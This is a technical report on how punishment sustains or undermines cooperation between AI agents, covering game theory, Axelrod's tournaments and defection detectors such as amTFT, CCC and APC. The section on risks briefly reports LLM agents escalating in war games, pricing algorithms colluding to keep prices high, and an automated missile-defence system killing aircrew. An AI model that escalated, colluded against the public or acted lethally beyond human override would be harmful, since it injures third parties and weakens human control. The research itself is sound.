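# When Punishment Undermines Cooperation Between AI Agents: Escalation, Retaliation Cycles and Misidentified Defection

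## How punishment sustains cooperation and how it goes wrong

In the study of cooperation, punishing an agent means making it worse off in the belief that it has defected. An agent defects when it takes a gain for itself that causes the other a larger loss, and cooperates when it acts for their joint benefit. An agent that expects to be punished for defecting has a reason to cooperate. This is a standard explanation for why selfish parties who meet repeatedly can cooperate without an authority to enforce it, and it applies to software as much as to people. The agents in this report are programs that choose their own actions. Some learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and others are large language models that pick moves in a game or act on somebody's behalf (LLM agents).

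Punishment can also damage cooperation when a program misreads what another program did and punishes it for a defection that didn't happen. The punished program may then retaliate, and since neither program has a record of starting the conflict, neither has an obvious reason to stop.

### One round and many

Researchers mostly study the problem in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each agent chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives the row agent's payoff first.

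| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are the temptation (T = 5), the reward (R = 3), the payoff for mutual defection (P = 1), and the sucker's payoff (S = 0).

If the agents play only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the other cooperates, an agent gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the other defects, it gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Two agents that reason correctly therefore get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Because 2R is larger than T + S (6 against 5), two agents that take turns exploiting each other do worse than steady cooperators, averaging 2.5 per round instead of 3.

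Repeating the game changes the calculation because each agent can now make the other's future worse. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, γ, which is the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to this one. At γ = 0.8, a point next round is worth 0.8 points today, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.64. γ can represent patience or the probability that there will be a next round. A steady 3 points per round is then worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).

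Repetition with a known last round doesn't sustain cooperation, at least between agents that reason it through. No punishment can follow the last round, so both agents defect in it. Since they will defect then anyway, they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The calculations below assume that the agents never know which round is the last.

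### How patient the agents must be

Grim trigger is the harshest simple strategy: cooperate until the first observed defection, then defect forever. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works out when it holds two agents to cooperation. An agent facing grim trigger can cooperate throughout and collect 3/(1 − γ). Or it can defect, take 5 now, and get 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation pays at least as well when

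3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying through by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least 1/2. In general the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

Tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move. It responds to permanent defection as grim trigger does, so the same threshold of 1/2 applies. But an agent facing tit-for-tat can also defect, cooperate in the next round while tit-for-tat punishes it, and then repeat the cycle. This yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − γ²). Steady cooperation is at least as good only if 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, which requires γ of at least 2/3. The general threshold is (T − R)/(R − S), which here is the defector's gain of 2 in one round divided by its loss of 3 in the next.

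| γ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.95 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.67 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.81 |
| 2/3 | 9.00 | 7.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.8 | 15.00 | 9.00 | 13.89 |

At γ = 0.6, grim trigger deters defection but tit-for-tat does not. If γ is the chance of another round, grim trigger works only when the game is expected to last at least two rounds, and tit-for-tat only when it is expected to last at least three. Harsher punishment also works on less patient agents, which is the basic argument for it.

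Suppose the other agent has defected once, and both agents will follow tit-for-tat from here on. Punishing the defection gives the punisher alternating payoffs of 5 and 0, worth 5/(1 − γ²) in total. Letting it pass restores cooperation, worth 3/(1 − γ). These are the same two quantities that set the threshold for deterrence, so an agent patient enough for tit-for-tat to deter it also does better by not carrying out the punishment. At γ = 0.8, for example, it earns 15 points by letting the defection pass and 13.89 by punishing it. Under grim trigger, the punisher does better by carrying out the threat, because once the other agent is going to defect forever, defecting earns 1 per round and cooperating earns 0. The drawback of grim trigger is that a single misreading ends cooperation permanently.

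### What the folk theorem allows

The folk theorem covers strategies beyond grim trigger and tit-for-tat. If the agents are patient enough and each sees exactly what the other did, almost any average payoffs that the game can produce are possible in equilibrium under some pair of strategies, as long as each agent gets more than it could secure against a hostile partner. In an equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its strategy alone.

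In this game a hostile partner can hold an agent down to 1 point per round. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, well above that minimum. An arrangement that gives one agent 4.3 and the other 1.01 also keeps both above it, as Garrido-Merchán shows. (A split of 4.9 and 1.01 is ruled out only because no mixture of the four outcomes yields that much.) Punishment can therefore sustain extortion as well as a fair bargain, so an equilibrium is very little evidence that two agents are treating each other decently.

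The theorem also assumes that each agent observes the other's moves without error, which is often untrue in real systems. When observation is noisy, any rule strict enough to deter defection will sometimes punish an agent that cooperated, so the designer has to weigh deterrence against mistaken punishment.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The theorem does not show which strategies do well against the programs people actually write. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested this by inviting people to submit programs and playing them all against each other, with the payoffs above. The first tournament drew 14 entries. The second drew 62 from experts and computer hobbyists, by Axelrod's count on the *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both without ever outscoring a partner within a match, since it never defects more often than the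 partner does. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, it does not try to beat its partner, and it is simple enough for others to understand.

The conditions were kind to cooperation. In the second tournament, the rules gave each move a 0.00346 chance of being the last. That corresponds to a γ of about 0.997, far above both thresholds. (In the event Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 moves, and used them for every pair.)

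Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the tournament's surviving Fortran code to working order and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, which originally placed third, won about 31%, so it could well have won the original tournament with different random numbers. It behaves much like tit-for-tat but has routines for escaping mutual defection and ending runs of alternating defections. Every 25 moves, it also checks whether the opponent seems random or hostile.

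Those routines earned no advantage, averaging 2.861 points per move against 2.878 for tit-for-tat, even though they seem to be just what a punisher needs. Knight and colleagues suggest that the routines had little to do because the original field was so cooperative. They also found that the field favoured tit-for-tat, and that several lesser-known entries do well against more varied opponents and when moves are subject to error. Because the original programs received correct information about each other's moves, tit-for-tat's victories are good evidence for reciprocity among programs that never misread each other, but weak evidence for anything deployed on a network where messages go missing.

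### Two ways to punish

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can punish only by ceasing to cooperate. This requires no separate punishment mechanism. If the partner is still cooperating, the punisher even gains in that round, receiving 5 while the partner gets 0. An agent trying to exploit its partner would make the same move for the same gain, so the partner has to guess whether a defection was meant as punishment or exploitation.

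Alternatively, agents can punish in a separate step after each round, for example by spending 1 point to deduct 3 points from another agent. The punisher can then keep cooperating while it punishes, and the target can see what the deduction is for, or at least that it is a deduction. But punishing uses up the punisher's points, while agents that leave it to others still benefit from the good behaviour it produces. A target with the same power can also spend a point to retaliate.

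The difference matters when comparing results, because the thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 apply to withdrawal in a two-agent game and don't indicate how large a fine should be.

### Three failures

Suppose two backup agents, A and B, work for different companies, and each sends the other a file to store every night. An agent cooperates by storing the file it receives and defects by refusing it to save disk space.

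Wrongful punishment is punishment of an agent that cooperated. It is the false positive of a defection detector.

1. On Monday B stores A's file and sends a receipt.
2. The receipt never arrives, and A logs a refusal.
3. On Tuesday A refuses B's file.

A retaliation cycle is a run of punishments in which each answers the one before.

1. On Tuesday A refuses B's file because of Monday's missing receipt.
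2. On Wednesday B refuses A's file because of Tuesday's refusal.
3. On Thursday A refuses B's file because of Wednesday's refusal.

Escalation is a retaliation cycle in which the harm grows from one reply to the next.

1. On Tuesday A refuses one file.
2. On Wednesday B deletes the forty files it already holds for A.
3. On Thursday A cuts B off from every service the two companies share.

In the retaliation cycle, both agents are correctly playing tit-for-tat. B stored Monday's file, so Tuesday's refusal looks unprovoked to B, and each agent's log shows the other defecting first. Under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the lost receipt reduces both agents' average payoff from 3 to 2.5 until something else interrupts the pattern.

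These failures can occur separately. A retaliation cycle may begin with a real defection and a deserved punishment. Wrongful punishment may go unanswered if the victim is forgiving or has no means of reply. Escalation is limited in the plain prisoner's dilemma because every defection is equally severe, so players can punish for more rounds but not more harshly in any one round. Real agents can usually do more than refuse a file, so a strategy's good behaviour in the matrix game is weak evidence that it won't escalate elsewhere.

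### Where this happens, and how the risk is classed

The designer of a reinforcement-learning agent sets its discount factor (γ) and memory explicitly, as in a textbook repeated game, and both choices affect whether cooperation can last. An agent with no memory of earlier rounds cannot punish. Garrido-Merchán points out that an experimenter who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 may have measured the grim-trigger threshold and learned nothing about the learning algorithm.

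LLM agents bring habits learned from human text, and the evidence on them is suggestive but so far indirect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes GovSim, a benchmark on which Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models in 2024 as users of a shared fishery, a common pasture and a polluted industrial site. Even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. The paper connects this result with earlier work on shared-resource games, where agents often respond to one agent's overuse by taking more themselves. That looks like retaliation, but an agent might also be taking what it can before the stock runs out, and a survival rate does not distinguish between the two. The paper also cites war games in which Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight nations. All five models showed some escalation, even from neutral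 starting conditions. Both results come from models of 2024, and neither isolates what an agent does after another agent wrongly punishes it.

A pricing algorithm that responds to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price may also be punishing defection. In that case, the cooperation consists of keeping prices high, which harms the public.

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures into three kinds. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, conflict is failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. Pricing algorithms that keep prices high fall under collusion. Retaliation cycles fall under conflict, which they define as any outcome, among agents whose interests partly overlap, where one agent could be made better off without hurting another. The backup agents at 2.5 each meet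 that definition, since both could have 3. Because the definition depends on waste and not on blame, one agent exploiting the other at 5 to 0 forever does not meet it, as every alternative would leave the exploiter worse off.

The causes of wrongful punishment are spread across the taxonomy's seven risk factors rather than listed under their own heading. Two of the factors are most directly relevant. Destabilising dynamics are feedback loops that arise when agents adapt to each other, often faster than a human can intervene. Commitment and trust includes threats that an agent carries out automatically. One of the report's examples is Perimeter, the Soviet system also known as "Dead Hand", which was built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was incapacitated. In another, from 2003, an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on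 board. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

Automatic retaliation has the same underlying problem as grim trigger. It may be credible only to the extent that no human can call it off, but someone needs to call it off when there is a false alarm. Hammond and colleagues note that this credibility gives people a reason to hand such threats over to AI agents. However, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, the announcement published alongside the taxonomy in February 2025, said that most of the dynamics it covers had not yet emerged.

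### The choices a designer makes

Anyone who builds a punishment mechanism, or has to judge one, faces seven choices, and each depends on the ones before it. For the backup agents they look like this:

1. What counts as defection. A has to decide whether a missing receipt is a refusal, and whether a file stored six hours late is one.
2. When to act. Some receipts will always go missing, so A needs a rule for how much evidence is enough.
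3. What to infer about the other agent. B may be greedy, or out of disk space, or punishing A for something that A never noticed doing.
4. How hard to punish, and for how long. A can refuse one file or end the arrangement.
5. Who punishes. It could be A, a third agent that saw both logs, or a person at one of the companies.
6. What to remember. If a refusal from March still counts in June, B needs some way to clear its name when the missing receipt turns up.
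7. How to test the result. Running A against a copy of itself is easy, but the agents it will meet are ones that somebody else built.

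## Defining defection so that an agent can recognise it

In the prisoner's dilemma, each move is labelled as cooperation or defection, so an agent knows at once whether its partner defected. Most environments have no such labels. For example, a robot on a grid moves up, down, left or right, and a backup agent stores a file, delays it, compresses it or asks for it again. Whether one of these actions is a defection depends on its effects on both agents, which may take a long time to appear.

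A common test case is Coins, a game in which a red and a blue agent move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Taking the other's coins is therefore a defection, but the only actions in the game are moves in four directions, with no separate action for taking the other's coin.

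Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, used two reward schemes to train agents for the game Coins in self-play, where an agent practises against a copy of itself. Agents rewarded only for their own points learned to grab every coin and averaged 2 points each per game, while agents rewarded for the pair's combined points learned to collect only their own colour and averaged 68. The two schemes produced a selfish policy and a cooperative policy, where a policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in every situation. An agent that holds both can cooperate by following one and punish by switching to the other. It still needs a rule for when to switch, which serves as its definition of defection.

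Lerer and Peysakhovich compared two such rules, and a companion paper added a third. This work is now old, and it used small networks and simple games, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current agent would behave. The definitions remain more useful, because a larger network doesn't remove the differences between them.

### An action the agent did not expect

The simplest definition of defection is any departure from the expected action. Lerer and Peysakhovich called the agent that uses this definition Grim, after grim trigger. At every step, Grim works out what the cooperative policy would do in the partner's place. If the partner does anything else, Grim plays the selfish policy for the rest of the game.

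In Coins, Grim agents in effect defected after a very short delay. Two Grim agents averaged 2 points each, the same as two selfish agents. Against a partner that always cooperated, a Grim agent earned 109 points and the partner lost 56, the same scores as when a selfish agent played that partner.

Grim can mistake cooperation for defection because there are many ways to cooperate. If a red coin lies two squares right and one square up, the red agent has three equally short routes to it. Two policies trained separately may prefer different routes, and Grim treats the difference as defection. Mismatches are more likely on an empty board, where almost any move is harmless and there is little reason for two policies to agree. Empty boards are common in this version of Coins because a new coin appears with a probability of only 0.1 per step. If the partner's moves match Grim's prediction 99% of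 the time, the chance of getting through 500 steps, the average length of a training game, without a mismatch is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

Grim also reverses the incentive that punishment is supposed to create. A partner that always cooperated with Grim lost 56 points, while one that always defected gained 3.

Matching actions can still work where the designer controls the list of actions and only one of them is cooperative. A backup protocol that allows only "store" and "refuse" comes close to this. Once agents can reach the same result in more than one way, the test for defection has to compare results rather than actions.

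### A gain for the partner

Lerer and Peysakhovich's own proposal, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), makes that comparison by estimating how much the partner gained from departing from the cooperative policy. It works as follows:

1. The partner takes action a in situation s. The agent looks up c, the action that the cooperative policy recommends for the partner.
2. The agent estimates the partner's gain, called the debit: D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, c). Here Q(s, x) is the total reward the partner can expect if it does x now and both agents cooperate from then on.
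3. The agent adds D to a running total, W.
4. As long as W stays at or below a threshold T, the agent keeps cooperating. When W exceeds T, it calculates a punishment length k, such that V(cooperate) − V(punish for k steps, then cooperate) > αW. V is the partner's expected total reward, and α is a number greater than 1.
5. The agent plays the selfish policy for k steps, sets W back to zero, and returns to cooperation whatever the partner did in the meantime.

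Suppose the payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with no discounting, T = 3 and α = 1.5. A defection earns the partner 5 instead of 3, so the debit is 2. This is below the threshold, so the agent lets one isolated defection pass. A second defection brings W to 4, which is above the threshold and triggers punishment. The partner loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection compared with cooperation, and its total loss has to exceed 1.5 × 4 = 6, so the punishment lasts four rounds and the partner loses 8. Since it gained 4 from the two defections, it ends up 4 points worse off than if it had cooperated.

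If the partner takes a different route to the same coin, its total reward is the same, so the debit is zero and the partner isn't punished. The debit is also close to the ordinary meaning of defection. The cooperative policy maximises the two agents' combined reward, so if the estimates are accurate, a partner that gains by departing from it reduces the observer's reward by at least as much as it gains.

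The table gives average points per game in Coins.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | A cooperator's score against it | A defector's score against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
| Always defects | 2 | 109 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| Grim | 2 | 109 | 2 | −56 | 3 |
| amTFT | 63 | 69 | −14 | 65 | 32 |

The last two columns matter most for deterrence. A partner of amTFT earned 65 by cooperating and 32 by defecting, so cooperating was, unusually, the better choice. Two amTFT agents scored only 5 points less than two unconditional cooperators, which suggests that they occasionally punished each other by mistake.

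The results were similar in a modified version of the Atari game Pong, where scoring a point earns a player 1 and takes 2 from the opponent, so the players do best jointly by hitting the ball gently back and forth forever. Two cooperators averaged −1, two amTFT agents −2, and two Grim agents −7, again the same as two selfish agents.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new selfish agent from scratch against a fixed partner in Coins. It learned to take everything when its partner cooperated unconditionally, but to cooperate when its partner was amTFT. This is better evidence of deterrence than the tournament scores, because the learner could look for ways to cheat. The researchers could not repeat the experiment in Pong because training was unstable.

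The hard part is estimating Q. Lerer and Peysakhovich mostly used rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the game. In half of them the partner starts with the action it actually took, and in the other half with the recommended one. Both simulated agents then cooperate, and the debit is the difference between the partner's average rewards in the two halves. This requires a simulator and a lot of computation during play.

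A neural network that predicts Q directly takes less compute, but small errors add up. With a threshold of 3, an agent whose estimate is too high by 0.01 per step will punish a blameless partner after about 300 steps. The network also needs training examples of what happens after a defection, and two cooperative policies never produce any, so Lerer and Peysakhovich had to add a second round of training with selfish and random behaviour mixed in.

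Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, built on amTFT and found that long rollouts made the debit so variable that agents detected defections that had not happened. They therefore calculated the debit from immediate rewards, which removes that noise but ignores any gain that arrives later.

The definition also misses harm that doesn't benefit the partner, because the debit measures only what the partner gains. If backup agent B deletes A's files and gains nothing, the debit is zero or negative, and A keeps cooperating.

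### A fall in the agent's own reward

An agent using amTFT has to see its partner's actions and know what rewards the partner gets from them. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) removes both requirements with an agent, CCC, that looks only at its own reward.

In a game called Fishery, two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point and mature fish 3, and fish mature as they swim across. Cooperating means leaving the young fish for the other side. If one agent defects by catching them, the other notices only that fewer mature fish arrive.

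CCC keeps track of its average reward so far and cooperates as long as the average is above a threshold:

T = (1 − α)·CC + α·CD

CC is the agent's average reward when both agents cooperate, and CD is its average reward when it cooperates and the partner defects. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the threshold is. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, CC is 3 and CD is 0, so an α of 0.1 gives a threshold of 2.7 points per round.

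In a short game, bad luck alone can push a cooperator's average below such a threshold, so the practical version simulates many complete games and replaces CC with a low percentile of the results (the 10th in Fishery, with an α of 0.05). CCC cooperates again when its average recovers, and a partner can speed this up by doing it a favour, which Peysakhovich and Lerer describe as "giving flowers to apologize".

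Because CCC judges by an average, it tolerates more defections after a long record of cooperation. With the same threshold of 2.7, three defections in a row after 20 rounds of mutual cooperation bring the average below the threshold (60/23 = 2.61). After 200 rounds, it takes 23. A partner that understands the rule can also defect in one round out of ten indefinitely, keeping CCC's average around 2.7 and earning 3.2 per round instead of 3. The leniency that protects an unlucky cooperator therefore also lets a calculating partner exploit CCC. This is consistent with the guarantee that Peysakhovich and Lerer prove, which is only that a partner doesn't gain in the long run from defections that push CCC below the threshold.

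In ordinary Pong, CCC did about as well as amTFT with far less computation. Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed the game so that conceding a point cost 20 points with a probability of 0.1, instead of 2 points every time. The expected loss is the same. In this Risky Pong, over games of 1,000 steps, the two agents had opposite weaknesses:

| | CCC | amTFT |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with a copy of itself | −0.2 | −3.6 |
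| Safety against a defector | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting | −5.7 | 2.5 |

(Safety is the agent's score against a defector minus the score that another defector would get in its place, so 0 means that the defector gains no advantage over it.)

A defector exploited CCC in Risky Pong because CCC reacts only to actual losses, which came too late. An agent that has conceded five points still has a 59% chance of having lost nothing. The amTFT agent reacts to the expected loss instead. However, two CCC agents cooperated almost perfectly with each other, while two amTFT agents did not. Peysakhovich and Lerer don't explain this difference, but a likely cause is that rare 20-point losses make the simulated rewards much noisier, so amTFT needs many more rollouts to avoid mistaking cooperation for defection.

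A dice game from Cushman and colleagues' 2009 experiments on people shows the same difference. One player divides money by choosing between two dice, one that usually produces an even split and one that rarely does. An agent like CCC would punish a player who chose the fair die but had an unlucky roll. An agent like amTFT would look at which die the player chose. People rely heavily on the roll. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that a good agent would need both kinds of information.

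CCC also attributes every loss to its partner. Its guarantee holds only if the long-run average reward doesn't depend on how the game began, and a disk failure that permanently halves A's storage would break that condition. A would then punish B for as long as they interact. For shocks that affect both agents equally, Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest tracking the inequality between the two agents' rewards. That would help, but the agent would again need to know its partner's reward.

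### Learning which actions do harm

The three definitions so far all depend on a cooperative policy worked out in advance. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a method, APC, that does not need one. Each agent trains a separate network, the defection predictor, to recognise actions that hurt that agent.

The predictor takes in what the agent observes and what everyone other than the partner is doing, and assigns a probability to each action open to the partner. Training maximises

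J = E[−r + βH],

where r is the observing agent's reward and H is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. The first term pushes the predictor towards the actions that would leave the observer with the least reward. The second, weighted by β, stops it from settling on a single action too early. In effect the predictor learns what a hostile partner would do.

The partner's actual action counts as a defection if the predictor gave it a probability above 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of available actions. With four actions the cut-off is 25%, the probability each would get if the predictor treated them all as equally likely. The punisher then fines the partner, and also loses something by doing so. The most harmful action receives the full fine, and any other defection receives a fraction of it, equal to that action's probability divided by the highest probability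 the predictor gave any action.

An agent using APC punishes only some of the defections it detects. It divides the game into time windows and counts a window as a failure if the partner defected frequently and no less often than before. The probability of punishing a defection is 1 minus the share of past windows that failed. After four failures in ten windows, the agent punishes 60% of defections. Against a partner that always defects, the probability falls to about 10% after ten windows, because the first window counts as a success by default.

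This saves the cost of fines that have no effect, but the most stubborn partner receives the least punishment. Tang and colleagues tested the rule against fixed strategies and against partners that learn. The learning partners moved towards cooperation instead of waiting out the fines, but nobody trained them specifically to exploit the rule.

Tang and colleagues then removed one component at a time. They tested APC in Coins and in three other games:

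- In Snowdrift, clearing a pile of snow gives every agent 6 points and costs the one who clears it 4.
- In Stag Hunt, two agents together can catch a stag worth 10 shared points, or either can catch a hare alone for 1.
- In Foraging, some agents can pick forbidden berries worth 4 points, which permanently reduces the value of everyone else's berries from 3 to 1.

| Collective reward | Full APC | Untrained predictor | Always punishes defection |
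|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 439 | 61 | 439 |

With an untrained predictor, agents fine each other essentially at random, and most or all of the gains from cooperation disappear. Accurate identification of defection therefore matters a great deal. But this comparison is only between a trained predictor and an essentially random one. No version of APC defined defection by the partner's gain, so we cannot conclude from it whether harm to the observer is a better definition.

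The adaptive probability made no difference to these scores. When APC agents train together, they soon stop defecting, so there is little left to punish. It helped only against partners that always defected, where an agent without it kept giving up reward to impose useless fines. The scores in the table would not show this benefit anyway, because they count only rewards from the game and leave out both the fines and what agents give up to impose them.

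### Where harm and defection come apart

In all four games, the actions that hurt the observer are the ones that also reduce the combined reward, so the results can't show what APC would do when an action does only one of these.

Suppose B needs to restore its systems after a failure and takes most of the shared bandwidth for an hour. A loses 1 point because its upload finishes late, but the restore saves B 5 points. If either agent could need to do this, both are better off with an arrangement that allows it. A cooperative policy trained on combined reward would include the restore, so amTFT would treat it as normal, but a predictor trained to find actions that lower A's reward would mark it as a defection.

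The same problem affects punishment. If A refuses a file and B answers by refusing one of A's, B's refusal harms A. Nothing in the predictor's training objective distinguishes a deserved punishment from an unprovoked refusal, so A may well punish B in return and start a retaliation cycle. This risk applies to agents that punish by withdrawing cooperation. Tang and colleagues avoid it because their agents punish with separate fines, and the predictor trains only on rewards from the game.

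The training objective creates another problem with the cut-off of 1/|A|. A predictor that learns this objective perfectly gives each action a probability proportional to e^(−r/β), where r is the reward the action leaves the observer. With β = 1 and four possible actions, three of which leave the observer with 0 and the fourth with −2, the predictor gives the fourth action a probability of 71% and each of the others just under 10%. Only the fourth is above the 25% cut-off, as it should be.

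If the harm shrinks from 2 points to 0.01, the fourth action gets a probability of 25.2%. That is still above the cut-off, and since no action has a higher probability, it draws the full fine. Unless all the actions are exactly equal, at least one of them counts as a defection in every situation, however trivial the harm. A real network would not always get such a thin margin right, so in practice the partner would be fined at random. Setting an absolute minimum for the harm that counts as defection would fix this.

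Tang and colleagues checked that fines increase with the severity of the offence. In a game where agents contribute to a common pool, contributing nothing drew the full fine, contributing a tenth drew 79% of it, contributing a fifth drew 70%, and contributing everything drew none. This shows that APC ranks the options within a situation correctly, but not that a minor offence in one situation draws a smaller fine than a serious one in another.

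APC detects the sabotage that amTFT misses, since deleting A's files harms A whether or not B gains anything. A designer could detect sabotage and still permit the restore by comparing the two agents' combined reward with what it would have been under cooperation. But this would bring back the requirements that APC was designed to avoid, including knowing the partner's rewards and deciding in advance what cooperation looks like.

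### When agents disagree about what is fair

Deciding which behaviour counts as cooperation is hard when there is more than one reasonable answer. Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that all cooperative policies are compatible and divide the gains in the same way, and left other cases to future research.

Suppose A has four times as much disk space as B. A's designer thinks each agent should store as many files as the other does, while B's designer thinks each should devote the same share of its disk. A stores forty of B's files and B stores ten of A's. B has refused thirty files by A's rule but has done its full part by B's rule, which makes any punishment from A unprovoked. Both agents' logs are complete and correct, so better monitoring would not help.

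Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. They illustrate it with a game in which two agents have to choose the same option:

| | Other chooses B | Other chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Choose B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Choose S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both agents want to match, but three well-known principles lead to different ways of doing so. Maximising the total payoff, the utilitarian principle, means choosing B (5 against 4). Maximising the smaller payoff, the egalitarian principle, means choosing S (2 against 1). Maximising the product of the payoffs, the Nash principle, means tossing a coin between B and S, because the average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, while either option alone gives 4. All three principles treat the agents impartially, so none is a pretext for selfishness.

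The disagreement can matter even when it is small. Garrido-Merchán considers a pie divided between a risk-neutral agent and a risk-averse one whose utility is the square root of its share. Under the Nash principle, the risk-neutral agent gets 0.667 of the pie. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky principle, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, it receives 0.618. More training can't settle which is right, because the choice is between axioms.

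If the risk-neutral agent runs amTFT with the Nash principle and its partner follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, the partner's utility is 0.618 per round instead of the 0.577 the agent expected, which adds a debit of about 0.04 each round. With a threshold of 1, the agent starts punishing after 25 rounds, even though its partner's play was fair by Kalai–Smorodinsky throughout. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same two principles to argue that one agent's fair outcome can be another's exploitation even when all payoffs are fully visible.

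Stastny and colleagues tested this in cross-play, where agents train separately and then play each other. They used amTFT, modified to accept any fairness principle, and LOLA, a learning method that accounts for how the other agent will learn in response. In the prisoner's dilemma and in Coins, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, the agents generally cooperated. In games with several fair outcomes, performance dropped slightly when both agents used the same fairness principle and collapsed when they used different ones.

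In the matching game above, the agents kept choosing different options and getting nothing, but they did not punish each other. Punishment appeared in a version of Coins with two kinds of coin. Both agents must step on a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and one of them benefits more from it. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement coin". The agents get the highest total payoff by collecting only cooperation coins. An agent that also cares about inequality expects the agent that benefits less to take a disagreement coin now and then. When that agent takes one, a utilitarian partner running amTFT treats this as defection and punishes it.

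Stastny and colleagues score the outcome from 0 (a complete breakdown) to 1 (the best outcome under either principle). The rows give the first agent's principle and the columns the second's.

| | Utilitarian | Inequality-averse | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same disagreement produces 0.12 in one direction and 0.92 in the other, probably because the agents' positions are unequal. When the agent that benefits more is the utilitarian, it refuses to let its partner have the extra coins that the partner expects. With the principles swapped, the agent that benefits more would allow the extra coins, but its utilitarian partner never takes them, so no conflict arises. If this explanation is right, disagreement is most destructive when each agent holds the principle that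 favours it, which is also the combination one should expect when companies choose their own agents' principles.

### Accepting more than one kind of fairness

Stastny and colleagues propose fixing this by giving amTFT a list of acceptable principles. When the partner departs from the expected behaviour, the agent first checks whether the partner is following another principle on the list. If so, the agent picks again at random from the list until the two agree. It punishes only behaviour that no listed principle can explain.

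Accepting a second principle works well even if only one agent does it. The score rises from 0.12 to 0.69 when the inequality-averse agent also accepts the utilitarian principle, and to 0.91 when it is the utilitarian agent that also accepts inequality aversion. In the matching game, coordination failed only between agents whose lists had nothing in common.

However, a flexible agent can lose out to an inflexible one. An agent that accepts both principles ends up following inequality aversion every time it meets a partner that accepts only that principle. Each company therefore has a reason to list only the principle it prefers, and if both do so, the result is 0.12 again. Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off is fundamental. They also prove that in some repeated games, two agents that follow different impartial principles and never forgive can end up with no more than each could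 have secured against a hostile partner.

The method also has practical limits. Somebody has to write the list, and each agent needs to know the other's rewards to tell which principle the other is following. Companies have reasons to misrepresent their agents' rewards. The method also doesn't cover disagreements about facts, such as how much harm a delayed backup causes.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) turns Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and war, into a benchmark for language models in which players also gain from disarming. On one simplified board, two players border the same neutral province. There is one efficient equilibrium in which the first player takes the province and another in which the second does, and in both the players punish anyone who deviates. If each player expected to own the province, each would therefore have grounds to punish the other.

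### Unequal agents

Some designers avoid choosing between principles by training agents to prefer equal rewards. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leads to wrongful punishment when the agents' circumstances differ.

The experiment used Harvest, a game in which ten agents pick apples. Apples grow back only if the agents leave some nearby, and any agent can "zap" another out of the game for 25 steps. Five agents received 0.5 points per apple and the other five received 1.5. So even if all ten behave identically, the second group earns three times as much.

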